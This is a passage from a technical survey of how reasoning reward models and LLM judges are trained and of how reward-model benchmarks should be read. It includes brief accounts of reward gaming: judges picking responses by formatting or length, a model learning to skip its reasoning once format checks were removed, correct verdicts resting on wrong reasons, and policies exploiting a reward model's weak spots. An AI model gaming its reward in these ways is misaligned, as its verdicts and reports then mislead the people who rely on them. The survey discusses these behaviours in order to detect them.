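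Sun and colleagues have the judge answer the user's request before it compares the two responses. They had noticed that models misjudge between 14% and 37% of the problems they can solve. A correct verdict earns a reward of 0.5 and a correct solution another 0.5, so a judge that guesses the verdict without solving the problem gets at most half the reward. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the solution, a scalar reward model scores it instead. With 20,000 training pairs, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average over four benchmarks from about 67% to 72.7%. The share of problems that the judge could solve but misjudged fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when the reward covered only the verdict.

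## Training the model to reason before it judges

Developers mainly teach a judge to reason before its verdict in two ways. One is reinforcement learning on the judge's own judgments, as in J1. The other is distillation, which trains the judge to imitate a stronger model's judgments. Reasoning reward models, which reason at length before they judge, are often trained with both. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such recipe step by step and measures how much each part adds.

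### The RM-R1 recipe

RM-R1 is a family of pairwise judges built on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language models, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The training data contains about 72,000 preference pairs, roughly two-thirds of them on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, and the rest on chat and safety requests.

Most of the pairs came from a public collection, Skywork Reward Preference 80K. The researchers first discarded about 30% of it because a certain formatting marker appeared in every rejected response in those pairs and in none of the accepted ones. A judge trained on them could have learned to look for the marker and ignore everything else.

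The researchers used about 8,700 pairs for distillation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a judgment of each pair, and about a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on difficult chat requests. For those pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty judgment and the right answer, and had it write a new judgment. They used the models in this order because Claude was good at easy tasks and attentive to safety, while o3 was better at hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. They then trained the Qwen model to imitate the finished judgments in a single pass through them.

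Because o3 had the answer in advance, some of its judgments may justify that answer without working it out. DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgments had the same problem and sometimes skipped the analysis.

RM-R1's prompt tells the judge to sort each request into one of two types before doing anything else:

- "Reasoning" covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. The judge solves the task itself, writes down its answer and then checks both responses against it.
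- "Chat" covers open-ended conversation, rewriting and safety questions. The judge writes criteria for this particular request, gives each one a percentage weight, justifies the weights and compares the responses criterion by criterion.

In both cases, the model quotes or summarizes the responses to support its comparison, and it ends with the letter A or B in a fixed format.

GRPO uses the remaining 64,000 pairs. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on the verdict, so the sorting, the judge's own solution and the weights go unchecked. The researchers also tried rewarding correct formatting, but it made no significant difference, which they attribute to distillation having already taught the model the format. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took 32 Nvidia H100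 GPUs.

### One judgment, with and without distillation

In one test, the user's whole request was "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A listed eleven symptoms without explanation. Response B listed seven, explained each one and advised the user to consult a healthcare provider. B was the preferred response.

The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 classed the request as chat and wrote four criteria: accuracy (40%), comprehensiveness (30%), clarity (20%) and helpfulness (10%). It gave accuracy the most weight because the question was medical. It then wrote that two of the symptoms in response A, painful red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss, were not typical of the disease, and it chose response B. A second judge, trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation, gave 40% to relevance and 30% each to comprehensiveness and clarity, with no criterion for accuracy. It chose response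 A, citing its wide range of symptoms and describing response B's explanation of the disease as possibly unnecessary.

Chen, Li and colleagues present the example as evidence that distillation teaches a judge to pick the criteria that matter. The distilled judge's criteria are clearly better, but its medical reasoning is shaky. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. The judge also didn't mention that B leaves out jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, two common signs that A includes. In training, this judgment would still have earned the full +1.

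### What each part of the recipe adds

The researchers built up the recipe one part at a time on the 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With written criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
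| With criteria and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

In this table, reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained by the full recipe, or about two-thirds. Each of the other parts adds 0.6 or 0.7 points. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude from these results that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, and the full recipe does score higher.

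Distillation's 0.6-point gain comes almost entirely from ordinary chat, where accuracy rises by 3.0 points, while accuracy on reasoning falls by 1.1. The ordinary chat category has only 358 pairs, so a 3.0-point rise is about eleven pairs. Reinforcement learning had lowered accuracy in that category from 95.8 to 92.5, and distillation recovered most of that loss.

The last step of the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the reward changed too. The versions without distillation received one reward point for a correct verdict and another for correct formatting, while RM-R1 received +1 or −1 for the verdict alone. Some of the 0.6-point difference could come from this change or from variation between runs.

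Distillation looks more valuable when it comes first. After distillation on the 8,700 judgments, without reinforcement learning, the same model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning alone. The benefits of the two methods therefore overlap considerably, and whichever comes second adds less. Reinforcement learning after distillation added 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style, and 1.0 on RMB, which covers 49 real-world scenarios.

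Stability may be a better argument for distillation. During reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model without distillation wrote steadily longer judgments as it learned to reason, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. The researchers suspect overfitting. The distilled model wrote long judgments from the start, then shortened them and later lengthened them again, while its reward rose smoothly. This is one pair of runs at one model size, and the two runs again used different rewards. Still, a builder who can't afford to repeat a failed run might reasonably pay for 8,700 judgments to avoid one.

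### Distillation and reinforcement learning in other judges

A weaker starting model depends much more on distillation. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 6,000 preference pairs. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten long judgments for each pair, and the researchers kept the longest one with the correct verdict. The Llama model first learned to imitate these judgments, then went through GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0.

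| Test | Untrained | Distilled | Distilled, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 67.5 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| RewardBench | 71.0 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 63.8 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

Distillation produced nearly all of the gain on the two outside benchmarks. Reinforcement learning mainly shortened the judgments there, from an average of 3,229 tokens to 1,799 on RM-Bench, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, reinforcement learning added 6.7 points. It seems to have taught the judge what this dataset's annotators prefer, and little of that carried over to other tests.

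Two differences probably explain the contrast with RM-R1. Llama 3.1 8B had no training in long reasoning, so reinforcement learning had little reasoning ability to strengthen until distillation added some. Hong's team also had only about 6,000 pairs for reinforcement learning, compared with RM-R1's 64,000.

In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the first explanation. They trained three models to imitate correct judgments by a version of QwQ-32B. Llama 3.1 8B started at 71.3 on RewardBench and gained 10.6 points. Qwen2.5 7B started at 79.8 and gained 4.3, and Qwen2.5 14B started at 82.3 and gained 6.5. The model with the lowest starting score gained the most, but the Qwen model that started higher gained more than the other.

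ReasonGRM itself uses no stronger teacher. Its builders began with QwQ-32B, gave it reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and had the resulting model write several judgments of each pair. From the correct ones they kept the judgment with the highest value of a score they call R*:

$$R^*=\bar p_{\text{reasoning}}\times\bar p_{\text{answer}}$$

R* is the average probability that the model assigned to its reasoning tokens, multiplied by the average for its answer tokens. If the reasoning tokens average 0.80 and the answer tokens 0.95, R* is 0.76. The idea is that hesitation and reversals add improbable tokens to a judgment, which lowers its score. The original QwQ-32B was then trained to imitate the selected judgments, and finally trained with GRPO on pairs that it still sometimes got wrong.

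Selecting correct judgments with R* helps only slightly. On the three smaller models, it beat choosing them at random by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 points. Hong's team kept the longest correct judgment and found that this worked better than keeping the shortest. It's still unclear from these results which correct judgments are best to train on, and keeping all of them probably works nearly as well.

The table compares the three judges' training stages on RewardBench. "Imitation" means learning from judgments written by a stronger model or by an earlier version of the same model.

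| Judge and starting model | Untrained | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| ReasonGRM, QwQ-32B | 90.4 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Think-RM, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 85.4 | not tested | 86.4 |

ReasonGRM started from QwQ-32B, which was nearly as good before any further training as RM-R1 was after all of its training, so most of ReasonGRM's ability came from the starting model. ReasonGRM's final training stage used only pairs the model found hard, yet accuracy on hard chat fell from 86.2% to 83.6%, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 92.6% to 96.1%.

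One of the paper's examples suggests that training made the model weigh errors it could already find more heavily than length and detail. A user asked how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. One response said four to five years. The other was longer and more detailed, but it said two to three years and then described a requirement that takes about five. Before training, QwQ-32B identified the contradiction but still chose the detailed response. After training, it identified the same contradiction and rejected the response because of it.

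Reward Reasoning Models (Guo and colleagues, 2025) are trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating written judgments. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version averages 81.7 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. That model started from a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model, so its score doesn't show that a judge can do without distillation altogether.

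Chen, Li and colleagues trained a second set of RM-R1 models from the same DeepSeek versions of Qwen, again without written judgments. At 32 billion parameters, this DeepSeek-based judge averaged 81.5, almost the same as Guo's model and the standard RM-R1 (81.2). It scored higher than the standard RM-R1 on RM-Bench's mathematics questions (91.8% against 80.2%) but lower on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%). DeepSeek's 800,000 general examples seem to help most when a judge must work out an answer, and the 8,700 written judgments when it must weigh what people prefer. At 7 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-based judge averaged 4.7 points less than the standard one, so the general examples did not make up for the lack of written judgments.

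All of these methods need labelled pairs. GRAM-R2, another model from 2025, aims to reduce that need by using self-training on unlabelled data to learn to reason about preferences.

### Model size and the length of the reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues report that larger models gain more from their training recipe. They plotted the relative improvement over three benchmarks at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, found a nearly straight line and extended it to 72 billion. Three points are weak evidence for what they call a scaling law. The pattern isn't clear on RewardBench alone, where RM-R1 gained 5.4, 5.9 and 5.6 points at the three sizes, if ReasonGRM's scores for the untrained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models are comparable. The average final score over the three benchmarks does rise with size, from 73.9 to 77.8 and then 81.2.

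To test how the length of reasoning affects accuracy, researchers trained five copies of a 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and tested each copy under the limit it had trained with. Accuracy rose with the limit. The experiment didn't test training a judge with a generous limit and cutting it afterwards, so a builder shouldn't assume that accuracy would hold.

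A judge can also use extra tokens to make several short judgments instead of one long one. To compare the two approaches, Hong's team trained a judge on short rationales written by people, about 100 tokens each, and took a majority vote over 16 of its judgments. On RewardBench, the vote used about 1,600 tokens per pair and scored 81.8, while Think-RM used about 1,400 tokens on a single judgment and scored 86.4. On RM-Bench, with roughly similar token counts, the vote scored 68.1 and the single long judgment 75.1. The short judgments apparently tend to miss the same errors, so voting doesn't correct them. However, the two judges were trained on different texts, and the QwQ-32B reasoning used to train Think-RM may have been better training material as well as longer.

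### Paying the judge to solve the task

RM-R1 prompts the judge to solve reasoning tasks, but its reward doesn't depend on the solution. S2J, a method from Sun and colleagues, splits the reward between the solution and the verdict, which shows what rewarding the solution adds.

One problem in the S2J paper gives the point (4, 7) on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1 and asks for a point on the graph of *y* = *f*(*x*) and the sum of its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2 and the sum is 10. Before S2J training, the model solved this correctly when asked to, but as a judge it marked the response that answered 10 as incorrect and chose one that answered 4. After training, it worked out the answer as part of its judgment and chose the correct response.

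The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each half of the reward. The first two columns of results show accuracy on the two parts of PPE, and the last shows the share of problems the model could solve but misjudged.

| Reward for | Questions with checkable answers | People's votes | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| The solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
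| The verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge than it was before training. It learned to solve problems but got no reward for using its solutions to judge. The RM-R1 model with the same size and starting point misjudged 31.2% of the problems it could solve, close to the 30.4% for the model rewarded only for its verdict. Instructing a model to solve the task first seems to do little to reduce these errors unless training also rewards solving it.

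The choice of training pairs also affects how often the model agrees with people's votes. When Sun's team trained on mathematics alone, agreement fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding knowledge questions brought it back to 59.8%, and adding the human preferences in HelpSteer3 raised it to 64.3%. The gap between solving and judging stayed at about 21% throughout, so a builder can add subjective data without losing the gains on checkable questions.

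### Organising the reasoning

Other researchers have kept the reward mostly unchanged and restructured what the judge writes. Jiao and colleagues argue that a judge that considers everything at once doesn't examine anything closely. Their model, BR-RM, works in two passes. In the first, it picks an average of 2.5 criteria per pair of responses from a fixed list of nine that includes factual accuracy and safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. Both passes receive the same reward, which depends on the final verdict and on whether the output follows the required format.

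The 14-billion-parameter BR-RM averages 84.2 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the 8-billion-parameter version averages 82.6, still above the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. But BR-RM starts from Qwen3, a newer and stronger family than Qwen2.5, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the two passes. The paper's own tests are better evidence. Removing the second pass lowered the larger model's RMB score by 3.7 points, and replacing it with a general instruction to reconsider lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Accuracy peaked at two passes and fell with three or four, perhaps because a judge that keeps looking for errors starts to report ones that aren't there.

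*Beyond Length Scaling* tests whether the right structure for a judgment depends on the task. The researchers rewrote judgments in two ways. A "breadth" judgment merges several independent judgments of the same pair of responses into one list of criteria. A "depth" judgment solves the task first and then assesses the responses on at most three criteria. The researchers trained four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one each on ordinary judgments, breadth judgments, depth judgments, and a mixture called Mix-GRM, which uses breadth for matters of preference and depth for matters of fact. All four then went through reinforcement learning on verdicts.

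| Judgments used in the first stage | Preference tasks, before and after reinforcement learning | Correctness tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 → 71.0 | 70.2 → 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 → 71.0 | 72.8 → 77.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, breadth did better on preference and depth did better on correctness, as the researchers expected. Afterwards, depth matched breadth on preference and was 6.2 points ahead on correctness. Depth, which means solving the problem first, therefore looks like the safer choice if a builder can use only one structure, though the mixture of the two was still the best on both preference and correctness.

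Longer text doesn't explain these results. The breadth judge wrote the most, averaging 824 tokens against 731 for the mixture and 702 for the depth judge, but it had the lowest overall accuracy of the four after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also made Mix-GRM better at choosing between the structures. It used the intended structure for 73% of test items after the first training stage and for 95% after reinforcement learning, although structure was not part of the reward. RM-R1's prompt makes much the same division, between applying criteria and solving the problem, and has the judge choose between them explicitly.

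In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these designs, the judge lists the differences between the two responses, marks each as material or not, and turns the material ones into criteria. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. To build the training judgments, the researchers had a much larger Qwen model write the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so that it couldn't tailor the criteria to favour one of them. They trained the judge on 50,000 of these judgments, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts, so that GRPO had both correct and incorrect judgments to compare.

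The paper's most useful result for other builders concerns a version that received its reward for the verdict alone:

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict and matching differences | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

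Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason, defined here as the evidence on a reference list. Training that rewarded only the verdict nearly doubled this share. The same training raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to which response is better.

RIGHTDIFF's claim to surpass all open-source reward models doesn't hold, because its comparison omits several stronger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter BR-RM, also from the Qwen3 family, scored 91.0 on RewardBench and 85.0 on RM-Bench.

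### Signs of a failing run

A sudden fall in reward, as in RM-R1's run without distillation, is the easiest sign of trouble to see, but it can have more than one cause. A judge whose text keeps growing may reach the token limit before it gives a verdict, and the scoring program usually counts a missing verdict as wrong. The reward then falls even if the reasoning is as good as before. With rewards of +1 and −1, a judge that guesses averages about zero, so an average well below zero suggests unreadable output more than poor judgment. Logging the share of judgments without a readable verdict, and the share cut off at the limit, separates the two causes.

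When Jiao and colleagues removed their format checks, the model learned to skip the reasoning and write only the final answer. To prevent this, they deduct 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a malformed output. In a group of eight with four correct verdicts, three wrong ones and one malformed output, the advantages would be 0.51, 0.20 and −2.62 respectively. The model therefore learns mostly to follow the format until malformed outputs become rare, and only then to reach the right verdict. Anyone using a milder penalty should watch for a sudden drop in the average length of the rationale, which could mean the model is skipping its reasoning.

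As judgments get longer during training, their length should be compared with accuracy on held-out pairs. In RM-R1's run without distillation, judgments grew longer as the model learned to reason, and this helped for a time. On RM-Bench, Think-RM's judgments before reinforcement learning were almost twice as long as necessary. If judgments grow longer over several checkpoints but held-out accuracy doesn't improve, the extra tokens only make the judge slower.

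Some failures don't appear in the reward. In RIGHTDIFF's experiment, the version trained on verdicts alone earned about as much verdict reward as the full version throughout training, while its stated reasons drifted away from the reference evidence. Its RewardBench score rose, but a drop on RM-Bench exposed the problem. A builder should therefore test checkpoints on a benchmark where length and style don't reveal the correct answer, and read a sample of the judgments that the program marked correct.

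## Choosing benchmarks and reading their scores

RIGHTDIFF's results showed that the same training can raise a judge's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. Scores on the same benchmark may also come from different test procedures.

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label marking the best one. The score is the share of prompts for which the model prefers the labelled response.

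### What the main benchmarks contain

The first RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Its coding pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and its safety pairs test judgments about whether a model should refuse a request. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that many of the chat pairs come from older chatbot tests, with labels checked by hand.

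*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing strong models. In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could pick the right solution from the formatting alone. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for some hard chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The best models already score above 95%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

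*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with groups of four responses, usually one right and three wrong. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. The source of the labels depends on the category. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks the response. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote among model answers and then verified every item by hand. A category called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well in this category if it scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The final score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count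 as much as the 495 in the largest category.

The 350 pairs in *JudgeBench* all come from difficult questions with checkable answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair therefore contains two answers by the same model in much the same style, which makes the pairs especially hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of a second set built from its own answers, although the second set also seems to be harder in general. A builder whose judge and policy share a base model should expect accuracy near the lower figure.

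RMB takes its prompts from WildChat and its labels from a language model, so a high RMB score means agreement with that model's labels. PPE's labels are more independent. One half of PPE uses 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The other half uses 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 sampled responses.

| Benchmark | Item | Source of the label | Chance | A high published score |
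|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pair | Older datasets, partly checked by hand | 50% | Above 95% |
| RewardBench 2 | Four responses | Programs, people and language models | 25% | 84.1% |
| RM-Bench | Pair in varied styles | Answer checks and people | 50% | 85.5% |
| RMB | Pair or longer list | A language model | 50% on pairs | 73.0% |
| JudgeBench | Pair in both orders | Answer checks | 25%, or 50% for a scalar model | 80.9% |
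| PPE, votes | Pair | Chatbot users | 50% | 68.6% |
| PPE, checkable answers | Pair | Answer checks | 50% | 76.8% |

These records date from 2024 and 2025. The best scores in late 2026 are at least as high, and newer models have probably beaten several of them. The JudgeBench score is from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Comparing a judge with the current best requires running a current model on the same items. No model can come close to 100% on the PPE votes, because people disagree about which response is better.

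### When style and correctness pull apart

RM-Bench is the most useful of these tests for finding a model that rewards length and formatting. One of its prompts is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give the scores that a scalar model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, assigned to three responses:

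| Response | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Says the cat illustrates superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The wrong sentence plus a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | No | 4.66 |

The model barely noticed the wrong word, and a few extra words with no useful content were enough to put a wrong answer first.

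The full benchmark includes each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the richer style in three of them ("easy"), the styles match in three ("normal"), and the wrong response has the richer style in three ("hard").

A model that chose responses by style alone, and at random when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as if it always chose at random, so readers should look at the hard score separately. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B led the original table with an average of 70.1%, but it scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where choosing at random would score 50%.

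The average can also hide a trade-off between two good models. Wang and colleagues trained one scalar model on English data, which averaged 79.9%, and another on multilingual data, which averaged 82.4%. The English model was 5.6 points better on easy comparisons but 8.9 points worse on hard ones.

### Why scores with the same name may not match

Scores fall when a benchmark uses four responses instead of two, but no simple formula predicts by how much. Zhou and Li (2026) tested the same models both ways in *RMGAP*. Their best scalar model picked the right response in 70.0% of pairs but ranked it first among four only 49.2% of the time. If the right response's comparisons with the other three were independent, the second figure would be 0.70³, or 34%. The real figure is higher because errors cluster: a model that misreads a prompt tends to get several of its comparisons wrong.

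A judge trained on pairs needs a different prompt to compare four responses at once, so the tester has to choose a procedure. Suppose the judge is right in 80% of comparisons and its errors are independent. The best response would then win both rounds of a knockout 64% of the time, but beat all three rivals 51% of the time.

When a judge scores each response separately, its benchmark score depends on how ties are counted. Malik and colleagues give half a point when the right response shares first place with one other, and a quarter when all four scores are equal. *Long-form RewardBench*, a 2026 benchmark for long responses, counts any tie for first place as an error. A judge that gave every response a 7 would score 25% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

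Repeated sampling also changes scores. With a single judgment, Wang and colleagues' generative models scored at best 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench. Averaging the scores from 32 judgments raised these results to 85.5% and 78.6% but took 32 times the compute. When a table compares one model's 32-judgment result with another's single-judgment result, some of the difference may come from the extra sampling.

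The results quoted earlier for RM-R1 and ReasonGRM come from the first RewardBench, which has a hard chat category that RewardBench 2 lacks. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each generative model in two ways, by having it choose among all four responses and by having it rate each response from 1 to 10, and reported the higher score. Their table therefore mixes the two methods, and taking the better of two results slightly inflates the generative models' scores.

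Copied scores aren't always reliable either. Malik and colleagues report a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1% for the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.5%. Most other scores in both tables agree closely, so the difference seems to come from a different version of the model or a copying mistake. A generative judge's RewardBench 2 score can be compared with another only if both papers state which form of the test they used.

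### How accuracy falls when both orders count

Position bias can inflate a score when a benchmark shows each pair in only one order. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 pairs. Regardless of order, it picks the better response in 60 and the worse one in 10. In the other 30, it picks whichever response comes first. If the order is random, about half of those 30 verdicts will be right, so the judge scores about 75%. If a pair counts only when the judge is right in both orders, it scores 60%.

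In general, let *a* be the accuracy averaged over the two orders and *f* the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. A changed verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it adds half a pair to the average and nothing to the stricter score. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy in both orders}=a-\frac{f}{2}$$

In the example, this is 75 − 15, or 60. J1's small judge with the consistency reward was 58.4% accurate in one order and changed its verdict on 28.7% of pairs. The formula predicts 44.1%, and the measured figure was 43.9%. The two differ slightly because the 58.4% covers only one order.

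JudgeBench uses the stricter rule, under which a coin-flipping judge scores 25%. If ties are allowed, a tie in one order and the right answer in the other counts as correct, so a judge that picks at random among A, B and "tie" scores 33%. GPT-4o scored between 51% and 57%, depending on the prompt, and Tan and colleagues describe this as barely better than random guessing. They compared it with 50%, which is the right baseline for a test in one order, but GPT-4o did far better than chance under their own rule.

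The order of the responses can't affect a scalar model, so its chance level stays at 50%. In the original JudgeBench results, the best scalar model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%. If Claude changed its verdict on 20% of pairs when the order was swapped, its accuracy averaged over the two orders would be about 74%. The stricter score, which counts those pairs as wrong, is a sensible measure of a judge's reliability, but accuracy averaged over both orders is fairer for comparing a pairwise judge with a scalar model.

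JudgeBench is also small. At 75% accuracy, 350 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Its coding category has 42 pairs, so a single pair moves that score by 2.4 points. RM-Bench has a similar weakness in chat, where 129 prompts determine a quarter of the final average.

### How well scores predict use

The evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in use is strongest for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had a version of Tulu 3 write 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

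Policy training gave a different result. The researchers used 17 scalar models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, and measured it on nine tests. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model's starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu and Skywork data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
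| Tulu, Tulu data with the labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 identified the terrible reward model. The nine reasonable models built from Tulu and trained on prompts like those in the PPO run differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all ended with similar scores, between 59.5 and 60.7.

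The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score. The reward model based on Llama Instruct had the best benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking answers, but training with it improved the Tulu policy by only 0.4 points. This happened even though Llama Instruct and Tulu share a base model and differ only in their later training. Reward models trained on unfamiliar prompts also produced weaker policies. Malik and colleagues therefore advise builders to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's starting model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model. All 17 reward models were scalar, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generative judge needs the same match.

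Frick and colleagues found an even weaker link for the first RewardBench. They had nine reward models, most of them strong performers on that benchmark, each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Their ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for Llama before DPO, and four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings.

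The researchers picked models that were already near the top of RewardBench, and within such a narrow range, small differences may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill, so this result doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of about 0.77. But the comparison favored PPE, because its votes, the final ratings and most of the training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. The study also used only nine reward models, one policy and one training method, so the exact correlation could easily change in a repeat. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, which may be a more widely useful finding. The reason may be that a policy can exploit any weak spot.

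The evidence for RM-Bench is weaker. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and policy results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The 0.55 figure is based on only four reward models and isn't significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so the abstract overstates the correlation by calling it strong.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy with each of three scalar reward models and tested the policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The multilingual reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and its policy scored 69.8 on Arena Hard. The English one scored 79.9% and its policy 87.0, while an older model scored 70.7% and its policy 80.7. The comparison is confounded because each policy also trained on its own reward model's prompts,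 and multilingual prompts may be poor preparation for Arena Hard. In addition, language models grade Arena Hard, and they may give higher scores to longer, more heavily formatted answers, as the English reward model tends to do.

Together, these experiments support using benchmarks to reject bad reward models and to choose among good ones for best-of-N. They don't support using a lead of a few points to choose between two good reward models for policy training.

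### Long responses and varied preferences

Responses in *Long-form RewardBench* average about 3,000 tokens, compared with tens or hundreds in most benchmarks. In four of its five categories, the reward model picks the best of four responses. GPT-4o produced the labels for these categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed them. The fifth category, reasoning, uses pairs of responses labeled by checking their answers. The overall score therefore combines four categories where random guessing would score 25% with one where it would score 50%.

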